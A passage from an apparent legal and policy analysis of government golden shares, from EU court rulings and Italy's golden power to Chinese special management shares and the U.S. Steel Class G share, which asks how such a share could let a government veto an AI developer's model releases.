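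The French government defended this by arguing that, because France had little oil of its own, it would need to requisition Elf's crude oil reserves abroad in a severe crisis. It believed it could do so only if the people running Elf remained in France. The Court accepted the aim but rejected the share, because the decree limited the minister's power only by referring to the national interest. Investors had "no indication whatever" of the circumstances in which the minister would refuse them. The Court rejected the power over the subsidiaries for the same reason, even though it only allowed the minister to object and did not require advance approval.

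France had offered to require approval only where a purchase might disrupt petroleum supplies. The Commission thought this inadequate and sued. The Court judged the decree as it stood, so it never decided whether the narrower version would have been lawful.

Belgium's golden shares covered SNTC, a pipeline company, and Distrigaz, a gas distributor. Each company had to tell the energy minister before it sold its strategic assets, pledged them as security or changed their use. The minister had 21 days to object on the ground that the plan would harm the national interest in energy.

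The minister could also appoint two representatives to each company's board. They had no vote, but within four working days of a board decision they could ask the minister to annul it as contrary to national energy policy. This request suspended the decision. If the minister did not annul it within eight working days, it became final.

The Court upheld both schemes for several reasons:

- The companies did not need approval in advance, so the government had to take the initiative and object.
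- The minister had to meet strict deadlines.
- The powers applied only to strategic assets and to particular management decisions about them.
- The minister could intervene only when there was a threat to energy policy.
- Any intervention required formal reasons, which a court could review.

The Commission argued that Belgium could have relied on long-term supply contracts or detailed rules for the industry instead. The Court doubted that planning alone would allow a quick enough response. It also thought that detailed rules could restrict companies more than a right to object in specific situations. The Court thus accepted that a narrow veto can be less intrusive than general regulation, which is an important point in favour of golden shares.

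The two cases differed less than this list suggests. The Belgian decrees referred to "the national interest in the energy sector", which is only somewhat more precise than the French wording. The Court also relied on the Belgian government's statement, which the Commission did not contradict, that ministers would have to give reasons and that companies could appeal. Belgium had never used the rights, so no company could cite a case in which a minister had abused them.

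Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (2002), an American law firm, stressed that the Court had rejected only the way France safeguarded its energy supply, not its right to do so. In principle, then, France could have kept a veto over Elf by drafting it better. Few governments seem to have found this option attractive, perhaps because a power that must follow published criteria is much less useful for bargaining with a bidder.

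### BAA and Volkswagen

The British government tried a different defence for its special share in BAA, which owned London's Heathrow and other airports. BAA's articles capped any one person's votes at 15% and required the government's consent before the company could dispose of an airport or wind itself up. Britain argued that these rights were ordinary terms of company law, which investors accepted when they bought the shares. It did not try to justify them on public interest grounds.

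The Court disagreed in May 2003, and Britain had to give up both the cap and the consent rights. The European Court of Justice's *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003) also covers the ruling against Spain's powers over five companies, including Telefónica. Britain therefore could not save its veto over BAA by writing it into the company's charter instead of a statute. An EU state that put an AI veto in a developer's charter should expect the same ruling.

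The European Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Járabo Colomer* (2001), issued that July to advise the judges in the French, Belgian and Portuguese cases, had concluded that golden shares were not in themselves contrary to EU law. It would have let governments organise the ownership of strategic companies as long as they did not discriminate against citizens of other member states, but the Court required considerably more.

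A German law of 1960 had much the same effect at Volkswagen as a golden share. It capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and let a holder of 20% block important decisions, where ordinary German company law would have required 25%. The state of Lower Saxony owned about a fifth of the company. The law also let Lower Saxony and the federal government appoint members of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers.

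Germany said the law reproduced a bargain between workers, trade unions and the state, who had all claimed the company after the war, and that the rules protected employees and small shareholders from domination by one large owner. In 2007 the Court answered that a private bargain becomes a state measure once parliament turns it into law. It also found that Germany had not explained why protecting workers required governments to hold a strengthened position in the company, especially since German law already put workers' representatives on the supervisory board.

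Germany then repealed the voting cap and the special right to appoint board members, but kept the 20% blocking minority. The Commission sued again and lost in 2013, because the 2007 judgment had ruled against the blocking minority only in combination with the cap. Lower Saxony kept its influence, but it had to own a fifth of Volkswagen to do so. Buying a similar stake in an AI developer would be a very expensive way to gain a say over it.

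### Did golden shares make companies less valuable?

The Court asked only whether a special right was likely to deter investors, and did not need evidence that any had stayed away. Whether golden shares have made companies less valuable is a separate question that is hard to answer.

BAA's shares rose by less than 2% when the Court ruled against the government's golden share, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*. This suggests that the golden share had lowered BAA's market value only slightly, but investors may have expected the ruling and already pushed the price up. They may also have thought a takeover unlikely, although a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial did buy BAA in 2006.

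The movements were larger when a particular bidder was involved, as at National Power and Jaguar. But they measure what shareholders stood to gain from a takeover at that moment, and don't show that a golden share makes a company worse run or less productive from year to year.

Comparing companies with and without golden shares is also difficult because governments have other ways of keeping control. Bortolotti and Faccio (2009), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, found that at the end of 2000 governments still controlled 62.4% of the privatised firms they studied in developed countries. Governments in common-law countries such as Britain typically used golden shares, while those in civil-law countries such as France tended to keep large shareholdings. A company without a golden share may therefore be under more government influence than a company with one.

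For an AI developer, the cost would depend heavily on which decisions the share covered. Investors who expect to profit from frequent new models might care far more about a veto over releases than about one over takeovers.

### From shares to statutes

After losing in court, governments still wanted to control who owned strategic companies, and many moved their powers from individual companies' charters into laws that covered whole industries. Italy passed a law in 2012 that replaced its special rights in privatised companies with a "golden power" to veto or set conditions on transactions in defence, energy, transport and communications. Parliament and successive governments later extended it to other sectors, including banking.

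Laws like this are a form of investment screening, in which a government reviews acquisitions on security grounds. A 2019 EU regulation coordinates the screening of investors from outside the Union and names artificial intelligence among the technologies that governments may consider. Each member state makes the final decision. Screening has an advantage over a golden share because the government does not need to have owned the company or made a deal with it. But screening applies only when someone buys a company, so a government cannot use it to stop an existing owner from releasing a model.

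The Court has applied much the same test to these laws. In *Xella Magyarország* (C-106/22, 2023), Hungary had blocked a Hungarian company from buying a quarry that produced gravel, sand and clay. The buyer belonged to a group with a parent company in Bermuda, and the government said foreign ownership could threaten the supply of building materials. The Court held that this was not a serious enough threat to a fundamental interest of society. It distinguished building materials from oil and gas, whose supply it had accepted as a matter of public security.

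#### UniCredit and Banco BPM

In April 2025, Italy used its golden power to impose conditions on a bid by UniCredit, the country's second-largest bank, for Banco BPM, the third-largest. According to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), the government required UniCredit to leave Russia within a set time, maintain its ratio of loans to deposits in Italy for five years, preserve its lending to large projects, and keep investing in Italian securities through Anima, an asset manager that Banco BPM had recently acquired.

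The government said it did not want Banco BPM's savers to finance Russia's economy during the war in Ukraine. It had another reason to dislike the bid, since the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, hoped to build a third large banking group from Banco BPM and Monte dei Paschi di Siena (Fortune, 2025). The Russian condition is easier to connect to national security than the loan-to-deposit condition.

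An Italian court drew roughly this distinction in July 2025. The administrative court of Lazio struck down the conditions on the loan ratio and project lending, but upheld the order to leave Russia and the condition on Anima's investments, according to Fortune (2025). Two days after the court published its decision, the Commission announced its preliminary view that Italy had broken the EU's merger rules. UniCredit still gave up the bid later that month and blamed the uncertainty over the golden power.

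The legal dispute continued after the deal ended. In November 2025 the Commission opened a second case, this time against the Italian law itself. It said the law could restrict the free movement of capital and companies' freedom to establish themselves in other member states, and that it overlapped with the European Central Bank's powers over banks. Italy responded by amending the law in January 2026, as D'Amario, Valoti and Lobaccaro explain. UniCredit dropped its own appeal in Italy, and the country's highest administrative court closed that case on 28 May.

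Both EU cases remain open. On 30 November 2026 a Commission spokesperson said, "we will use every tool available, including enforcement actions", according to The News International's *EU commission promises 'enforcement actions' against Italy* (2026). The statement did not announce a new penalty. On 1 December Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UniCredit* reported that the Commission was still studying Italy's January reply and would not predict when the case over the bank merger would end. The Commission wants Italy's law to rest on clear criteria, so that the government has to justify each intervention on security grounds, which is close to what the Court told France in 2002.

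Unlike Telefónica, UniCredit did not raise its offer after the government intervened. More than sixteen months after UniCredit withdrew, it is still unclear whether the EU will find the conditions unlawful. A government can therefore permanently stop a transaction with a power that later turns out to be illegal, because buyers cannot keep money committed for as long as the courts take.

### A lawful share in an AI developer

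If Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, were in an EU country, the Elf judgment would make the minister's veto over large shareholdings very hard to defend, because the charter sets no standard for the minister's decisions. The veto over releases at least has a trigger, the cyberattack test, but it is also vulnerable because the charter does not say when the minister may refuse consent for a model that scores above the threshold. QinetiQ's 2010 terms, which made the minister's decisions final and did not require reasons for them, would be a poor template for an EU state, at least outside the defence industry.

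Larkfield could instead adopt something like the Belgian scheme. Its charter would list the weights of its most capable models as strategic assets. The company would have to notify the minister, with test results, before it published those weights, sold them or moved them abroad. The minister could object within 21 days if the plan posed a serious threat to public security, but would have to give reasons, and a court could overrule the objection. The 21 days would have fitted within the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

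The Belgian scheme needs one change. Belgium told the Court that notifying the minister did not itself suspend a company's plans. That may be acceptable for the sale of a pipeline, which a government can try to reverse, but Larkfield would have to wait until the minister's deadline passed before publishing any weights. This wait moves the scheme closer to the advance approval that the Court dislikes, though the Court allows advance approval when a later check could not achieve the same aim. That justification looks strong for published weights but is weaker for a model that Larkfield runs as a service and could still withdraw.

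The Belgian board representatives could also gain time, because their objection suspended a decision at once. The whole procedure took at most twelve working days if they had attended the meeting. At an AI developer, this would work only if the charter required the board to approve major releases. The procedure could also cover internal deployment if the board had to approve the use of new models inside the company.

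Precise criteria would be difficult to write. A clause limited to cyberattacks would not cover a model that gives dangerous help with biology, but one covering any unacceptable risk might be too vague to survive in court. The charter could name several kinds of serious harm and let the minister update the tests for each, provided the minister published every change before it took effect. That would preserve some flexibility, although the charter still would not cover a danger that nobody had thought to list.

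The minister would also have to base any refusal on security. A refusal meant to protect jobs at Larkfield, or to give another national company time to catch up, would have little chance in court. In the Volkswagen case, the Court said that governments may rely on a public interest only where EU legislation does not already provide the necessary protection. Since the EU's AI Act already gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models, Larkfield's lawyers would argue that the national veto was unnecessary. The government would have to show that its share covered a danger that the Act did not, or that it could stop a release when the Commission would act too late.

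## China's one-percent stakes in internet companies

The Chinese government has used golden shares mainly to influence what internet companies publish, whereas European governments used them mainly to control who owned a company. In the Chinese version, the "special management share", a state-linked investor typically buys about 1% of the subsidiary that runs a company's business in China and receives a board seat and a say over content.

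*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) traces the idea to 2013, when the Communist Party proposed such shares for state-owned media companies it was restructuring. State groups later bought these shares in private companies too. In 2016 China's media regulator advised these groups to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report that the NZ Herald republished.

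Companies had a strong reason to accept the stakes because they needed the state's permission to carry news. Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) cites a 2025 article in which Angela Xiao Wu argues that private platforms "conceded certain decision-making powers to the state" to get streams of news data. The arrangement resembles a subsidy condition, except that the state offers access to news instead of public money.

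### ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary

ByteDance owns TikTok, its Chinese sister app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. In April 2021 three state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary. One of them was a fund connected to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The payment was little more than a formality, since it valued the whole subsidiary at only 200 million yuan, or about $30 million.

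The state groups held the stake through a company called WangTouZhongwen, which could nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervised online commentary. The Financial Times obtained the subsidiary's charter and bylaws, which gave him a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit distribution. He could also vote on the appointment and pay of the three most senior executives.

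The other two directors could outvote him on some of these matters, but he had much more power over content. The company needed his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who at Chinese internet companies is the chief censor. He could also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair, and call a board meeting whenever he wanted.

Control over who becomes editor is useful when a company makes too many decisions for an official to review. No board member could check every video on Douyin, so the state helped choose the person responsible for them. A government could ask to approve an AI developer's head of safety, much as Britain's Ministry of Defence had to approve the chair of QinetiQ's compliance committee. The head of safety would learn about internal deployment as well as planned releases, but would still be the company's employee.

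Wu Shugang's rights applied only to the subsidiary. ByteDance said the subsidiary held the licences for Douyin and Toutiao and had no "visibility or input" into the group's global operations. In 2022 executives removed "ByteDance" from the subsidiary's name to distance the group's Chinese business, and Wu, from its products abroad.

At a congressional hearing in March 2023, Representative Dan Crenshaw cited the golden share in arguing that the Communist Party controlled TikTok, which the company's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, denied (The Wire China, 2023). Angela Xiao Wu concludes that the shares have made it harder for Chinese companies to benefit from foreign markets. An AI developer with customers abroad could face the same suspicion even if its government could veto only dangerous releases.

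Sayari (2026), which sells corporate ownership data, cites another explanation for the purchase from media reports, that the CAC was responding to the Trump administration's attempt to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. If so, the share was an odd choice, because one director of a Beijing subsidiary had no obvious way to stop a sale in the United States.

### Bargaining over who holds the share

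The CAC's fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary on 4 January 2023. People involved told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video service, Youku, and its web browser. The subsidiary appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, who shares a name with a mid-level CAC official. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* put the entertainment and culture business at around 4% of Alibaba's revenue, so the stake gave the state no direct say over most of the group.

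Some companies tried to choose which part of the state would hold the stake. The video company Bilibili wanted an entity from Shanghai, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, wanted one from its home city of Shenzhen. At Kuaishou, another video company, Beijing's state broadcaster took the stake. A city government that wants local jobs and tax revenue may well be an easier shareholder than the national regulator. Tencent apparently did not get the shareholder it wanted, since Cheng and Lim list one of its subsidiaries among the CAC fund's investments.

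### Do the shares change what companies do?

The documents show that the state's director at ByteDance had real powers, but not that he used them. No formal veto by a state-appointed director at any of these companies appears to have become public. As at QinetiQ, the absence of a public veto is only weak evidence that the state lacks influence, but it means that most claims about the shares' effects are inferences.

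Sayari makes the strongest claim, that such shares "effectively give the CCP control" over platforms with billions of users. It says the shares carry vetoes over content algorithms and strategic transactions. The ByteDance documents support only part of this. Wu Shugang's firmest rights concerned the editor and the content committee, and the other directors could outvote him on some business decisions.

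Cheng and Lim think the influence is subtler, and that companies with state shareholders or directors pay closer attention to political signals and adjust their plans without receiving an order. This could affect what research they fund, where they expand and how they manage data. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because companies without a state shareholder also have good reasons to anticipate what the government wants. For example, the founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com hold positions in national political bodies.

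Cheng and Lim examined fifteen "AI National Champions", companies that the government chose to lead particular areas of AI, and found no state equity in ten of them. They counted only stakes in the listed parent or main operating company, so Tencent is counted as having none, although the state holds a stake in one of its subsidiaries. If most of these companies follow government priorities, state shareholdings can't be the main reason.

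The other view is that the shares mostly formalise control that the state already has. During a crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, the government used its powers as a regulator to block the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company that Alibaba's co-founder set up, and to bar the ride-hailing company DiDi from accepting new customers.

The government kept these powers over companies in which it owned a stake. The CAC had invested indirectly in Full Truck Alliance, a freight platform, but still opened a surprise cybersecurity review of it in July 2021, two weeks after its New York listing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, warned in *China's golden tech grab* (2022) that companies should not expect protection in return for golden shares. Her book *High Wire* (2024) describes how the state expanded its golden shares during the crackdown.

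This second view is more convincing for the largest decisions. A government that can stop a company from listing or taking customers hardly needs one vote out of three. The share is probably more useful in routine matters, where a fine or an investigation would be slow and clumsy. The government's director hears about plans at board meetings and can reject an unsuitable editor without accusing the company of breaking the law.

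The Chinese experience is a poor guide to what a 1% stake could achieve elsewhere, because the Chinese government also has regulatory power over the companies. A ByteDance executive who ignored Wu Shugang, the government's director, would have had to consider how the regulator might respond. In a country where regulators have less power, an AI developer could outvote the government's director and, if it acted without the government's required consent, defend itself in court.

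### State investors in AI developers

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all build advanced AI models, so special management shares already exist in corporate groups that develop them. However, the publicly known rights attached to these shares mainly concern media content and apply to particular subsidiaries. None explicitly covers the release of an AI model. Since August 2023, China has also had national rules for generative AI services, which let the government regulate these products without owning a stake in the developer.

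The position at the newer AI companies is less clear. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the ownership of five of them through Chinese corporate filings. The closest thing to a special share was at DeepSeek, where a national AI fund held 0.28% in August 2026. Under the reported terms of DeepSeek's first funding round that June, the fund was the only outside investor with a vote. According to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), all the others had to invest through an entity held by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and give up their voting rights.

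That exception suggests that the vote mattered to the state, but the vote is not a veto. Liang had an 81.6% economic interest and controlled the other investors' votes, so he could easily outvote the fund. There is no public evidence that the fund also received a board seat or a consent right.

State investors supplied about 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2% in the first, though the national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan in each. The second round raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). China Mobile, China Telecom and other second-round investors hold their interests through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). These figures don't show who can block a decision.

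State investment in other companies can be harder to see. No government body is a direct shareholder in Moonshot AI's Beijing company, but WireScreen traced the investment funds that own shares back to their own investors and found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1%. The largest was the national pension fund, with 7.4%. Such an indirect investor would ordinarily have little say in running the company. The state's role is more visible at the speech-recognition company iFlytek. A subsidiary of China Mobile owned about 12% of iFlytek in 2021 and has a representative on its board and a seat on a committee that advises on research priorities.

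WireScreen warns that ownership is not the same as control. Its method could easily miss a golden share, because a company register shows who owns the shares, while special rights may appear only in the bylaws. The special rights at ByteDance became widely known because journalists obtained the documents. Other AI developers may have accepted similar terms without outsiders knowing.

### How Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus

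When Meta bought the AI company Manus, Beijing relied on a foreign investment regulation, and there is no sign that the state held a special share in Manus.

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In the summer of 2025 the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Chambers and Partners point out that the deal was formally between an American buyer and a Singaporean company.

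China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* gives the timeline). In March, officials called Manus's two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report summarised by Quartz (2026). On 27 April, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to reverse it.

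China ordered Meta's acquisition of Manus to be unwound under its Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021 (Zhou, *The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. The public announcement referred only to "laws and regulations" and did not explain the danger (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026), so other companies had to guess how far the policy went. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a Chinese commentary, argued that the decision was not a ban on AI companies going abroad.

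The order came after the purchase had closed in December and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data created since the acquisition.

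A special management share in a Chinese subsidiary might not have stopped this deal, because Meta was buying a company in Singapore. Many Chinese AI companies have had a similar structure, with a holding company abroad and the business in China. A government that wants to use a share to prevent a takeover needs to hold it in the parent company, or at least have a veto over moving the subsidiary's staff and technology elsewhere.

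The review succeeded in reversing a change of control, but it is hard to know how much of that was due to the regulation. The reported travel ban put the founders under personal pressure that a golden share could not create and that many governments could not lawfully apply. The order also could not undo whatever Meta's engineers had learned in the four months before it. It dealt only with who owned Manus, and the company continued to offer its AI agent to the public throughout the dispute.

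## The U.S. Steel golden share

The United States used its investment screening law to obtain a golden share in U.S. Steel ten months before China used its own screening law, without such a share, to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single share and the right to block plant closures, price cuts and several other decisions. Within three months, the government threatened to use that right, and U.S. Steel gave way.

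### How a blocked sale produced a share

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses for security risks. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. If CFIUS finds a risk, it can require a national security agreement, a contract in which the companies accept obligations so that the deal can go ahead. The president can also prohibit the deal.

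In December 2023 Nippon Steel agreed to pay $55 a share for U.S. Steel, about 40% more than the market price. An American rival, Cleveland-Cliffs, had offered $35 that August. U.S. Steel's shareholders approved the sale by a large majority, but the United Steelworkers union opposed it, and so did Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump during the 2024 election campaign. CFIUS concluded that the purchase threatened national security but could not agree on a remedy, according to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a commentary in the Harvard Law Review. CFIUS referred the decision to Biden, who prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025.

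The companies sued, arguing that Biden had made up his mind before CFIUS investigated. The court never decided the case, because Trump ordered CFIUS on 7 April to review the deal again. He relied on a standard provision in Biden's order that let the president issue further orders. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) notes that no president had previously reopened a review that a predecessor had closed.

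On 13 June Trump amended Biden's prohibition instead of cancelling it. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* makes the purchase unlawful unless the companies sign a national security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". They signed, and the sale closed on 18 June. A serious breach could put Nippon's ownership of U.S. Steel in doubt. That penalty would be far out of proportion to closing one mill, much like Lawson's threat to replace Britoil's entire board.

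The agreement is confidential, but the companies published a summary. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists the main terms. Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028. U.S. Steel's chief executive and most of its directors must be US citizens. Three independent directors form a Government Security Committee, which supervises compliance and reports to both the board and the government. Like QinetiQ's compliance committee, it gives the government a source of information inside the company.

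### What U.S. Steel needs permission to do

The government holds the only share of U.S. Steel's Class G preferred stock. The share pays no dividends and, unlike the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, has no economic value. It carries no general voting rights, and the government cannot transfer it, but it lets the government appoint and remove one director.

The charter also lists decisions that need the government's written consent. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the June 2025 text. Without consent, U.S. Steel may not:

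- amend or waive any part of its charter, except as the national security agreement provides;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal domicile out of the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the investments it promised;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, except for a "Temporary Idling" or because of events beyond its control;
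- disregard the government's recommendations on action under trade law;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers;
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a published market index;
- accept direct financial assistance from the Japanese government, apart from commercial financing and support for research in Japan;
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
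- materially change where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, unless it means the change to benefit the company or its customers.

Some of these terms are unusually precise. For example, anyone with the sales records can calculate whether prices have fallen below 85% of the index. The last item is much weaker, because a company can nearly always say it changed suppliers for its own benefit. The companies' summary also mentioned a veto over moving production or jobs abroad. The charter's list has no separate item on this, but the unpublished agreement may cover it.

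The clause begins "The Corporation shall not", so it binds the company itself, unlike most of the Moelis terms. Managers therefore cannot avoid it by keeping a decision from the board.

The charter also makes any act taken without the required consent "null and void". This is a strong remedy for a merger or a charter amendment, because a court can treat either as if it had never happened. But a court's declaration would not restart a closed furnace or retrieve published model weights.

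The clause sets no deadline for the government to answer. As with the British limits on shareholdings, the company has to wait if the government says nothing.

### The clause that names Trump

While Trump is president, the company needs "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments, the agencies that monitor the agreement. The White House told reporters that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is", according to Spotlight PA (2025). The text does not support this, because the next president would not personally hold the consent right.

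Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global (2025) that direct presidential involvement was unique, but that one could argue it hardly matters because the agencies report to the president anyway. The president does have the final say either way, but agency staff study a question and record their reasons, while the charter lets one person refuse consent without that process.

The charter also bars certain people from acting as Trump's designee, including anyone working for Ancora Holdings, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's chief executive earlier in 2025. S&P Global reports that the charter names three individuals, among them Alan Kestenbaum, whom Ancora had proposed as a new leader. U.S. Steel evidently saw that a personal veto could be valuable to its opponents and negotiated some protection against them.

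Trump filled both positions five months after the sale, in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* of 20 November (Trump, 2025). He stated that he held the Class G share, and he named William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, as his designee and David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the Class G director. Both serve while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

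The companies had described this director as independent. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon, but he is a government employee, and as a director he owes loyalty to U.S. Steel. If he learned of a plan to close a plant, he would have to decide how much he could tell his colleagues at the Commerce Department. An official on an AI developer's board would face the same problem with test results, so the charter or an agreement should specify what the director may pass on.

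### Granite City

U.S. Steel had been winding down its plant in Granite City, Illinois, for years before Nippon bought the company. It idled one blast furnace in 2019 and the other in 2023, according to NPR Illinois (2025). After that, the plant made no steel of its own, and its workers processed slabs shipped in from elsewhere.

In early September 2025 the company told the plant's roughly 800 workers that operations would stop in November. It said it would keep paying them and would not lay anyone off. After learning of the plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, and told him that he would not allow the plant to stop and that Trump would use the golden share, according to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting. In a television interview on 11 September,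 Lutnick called the idea of paying people at an idle plant "nonsense".

Paoli does not explain how Lutnick heard about the plan. Lutnick hardly needed an inside source, because the company had told 800 people of it about two months before the plant was due to stop. An AI developer, by contrast, has no reason to give hundreds of outsiders two months' notice of a release.

On 19 September U.S. Steel announced that it would keep sending slabs to Granite City "indefinitely". It said it had found a solution but did not describe it.

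#### A threat or a veto?

*Tools of Statecraft* describes this as the first exercise of the government's veto. But the White House said the administration had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). No written request from the company or written refusal by Trump has become public.

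Under the charter, U.S. Steel needed Trump's written consent if its plan amounted to idling the plant, so he could block the plan without issuing anything. Lutnick told Burritt that Trump would not consent. Ian Lang stopped Southern Company's bid for National Power in a similar way.

U.S. Steel may not have needed consent, because the charter exempts temporary idling and the company planned to keep the workforce on its payroll. The union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments. U.S. Steel said it was in full compliance and declined to discuss the White House's account. Because the company backed down, no court had to decide what "idle" meant.

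Besides the threat, the company faced a local outcry. Nikki Budzinski, the Democrat who represents the area in Congress, credited the reversal to pressure from her and others. The golden share probably still mattered most. The company had gone ahead with unpopular cuts at Granite City before, but this time it changed its mind within days of a call from an official who could refuse consent.

#### What happened to the plant

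Granite City has since done better than its workers could have expected in September. U.S. Steel announced on 4 December 2025 that it was restarting one of the plant's two blast furnaces (*U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B*, 2025). By 30 March 2026 the furnace was producing steel and the company had hired about 400 people to support it, according to U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel Restarts Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2026).

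The company attributed the restart to customer demand and ordinary business planning. If that is right, Lutnick stopped the company from idling a plant that it wanted to expand three months later. But the company may have preferred not to credit the government. Either way, the charter let the government object to idling the plant but did not let it order a furnace restarted.

The protection for Granite City ends on 18 June 2027, eight years before the protection for the other plants. After that, U.S. Steel can close the plant without anyone's approval, even though Trump will still be president and the golden share will still exist. Ford and General Motors could similarly have waited for the British government's golden share in Jaguar to expire.

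### After Granite City

No later use of the share appears to have become public by early December 2026. The company has continued to announce investments that the share protects. In June 2026 it pledged up to $2.5 billion for its Mon Valley plants near Pittsburgh, including a new mill to replace an 87-year-old one. *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion in upgrades to Mon Valley* (Dufalla, 2026) reports that this is part of the $11 billion commitment. Nippon may have wanted to spend much of this money anyway. Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether Nippon had offered the $11 billion or the government had demanded it.

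The share also affected the company's negotiations with its union in 2026. According to *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law report republished by Portside, Indiana University law professor Alvin Velazquez said the union entered the talks with some job protections it would normally have had to bargain for. Other observers thought the share might make the company more cautious about raising wages, because it could no longer freely cut investment if business got worse.

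The union mainly feared that Nippon would move work from union plants to non-union ones in Arkansas. The golden share does not prevent this. In November 2026 the union and the company reached a tentative contract (Weiss, 2026, *USW says it’s reached a tentative contract agreement with U.S. Steel*). The union said the contract included a commitment to invest $4.5 billion in union-represented plants (Inside INdiana Business, 2026, *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract*). The union had to bargain for this commitment because the government had not put it in the charter.

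### Is the share lawful?

#### CFIUS's power to demand it

Section 721 lets CFIUS "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to deal with a security risk. *Tools of Statecraft* argues that this easily covers a golden share. CFIUS must be able to monitor the companies' compliance, and an agreement has to resolve the concerns the acquisition raises, but the government decides what those concerns are. Cooley and colleagues dislike the precedent but agree that nothing currently stops CFIUS from asking for such a share without the president's involvement.

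The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With "Golden Share"* notes that some commentators compared the deal to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. The comparison is weak because no statute authorised Truman's seizure, while Congress expressly gave CFIUS the power to make agreements. The companies also consented to the conditions and could have avoided them by dropping the sale.

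A better objection is that the conditions seem only weakly tied to the buyer being foreign. U.S. Steel had idled both of Granite City's furnaces before Nippon owned it, so an American owner might well have closed the plant too. It is also unclear how Japanese ownership made employees' base salaries a security matter. The government could answer that a foreign owner has less reason to keep American plants running in a crisis, but that is a more plausible reason for conditions on furnaces than for conditions on salaries.

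This objection would be more serious for an AI developer. A model that can find security flaws is dangerous to release whether the developer's owner is American or Japanese. CFIUS could reasonably stop a foreign buyer from moving the model's weights abroad, but a veto over every public release would address a risk that existed before the acquisition. The developer could argue that section 721 does not authorize such a veto.

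CFIUS also has no role unless there is a foreign investment to review, so a developer with only American investors would not come before it. It can review takeovers and some minority investments in sensitive technology companies, so it might review a developer that raises money abroad.

#### Delaware law

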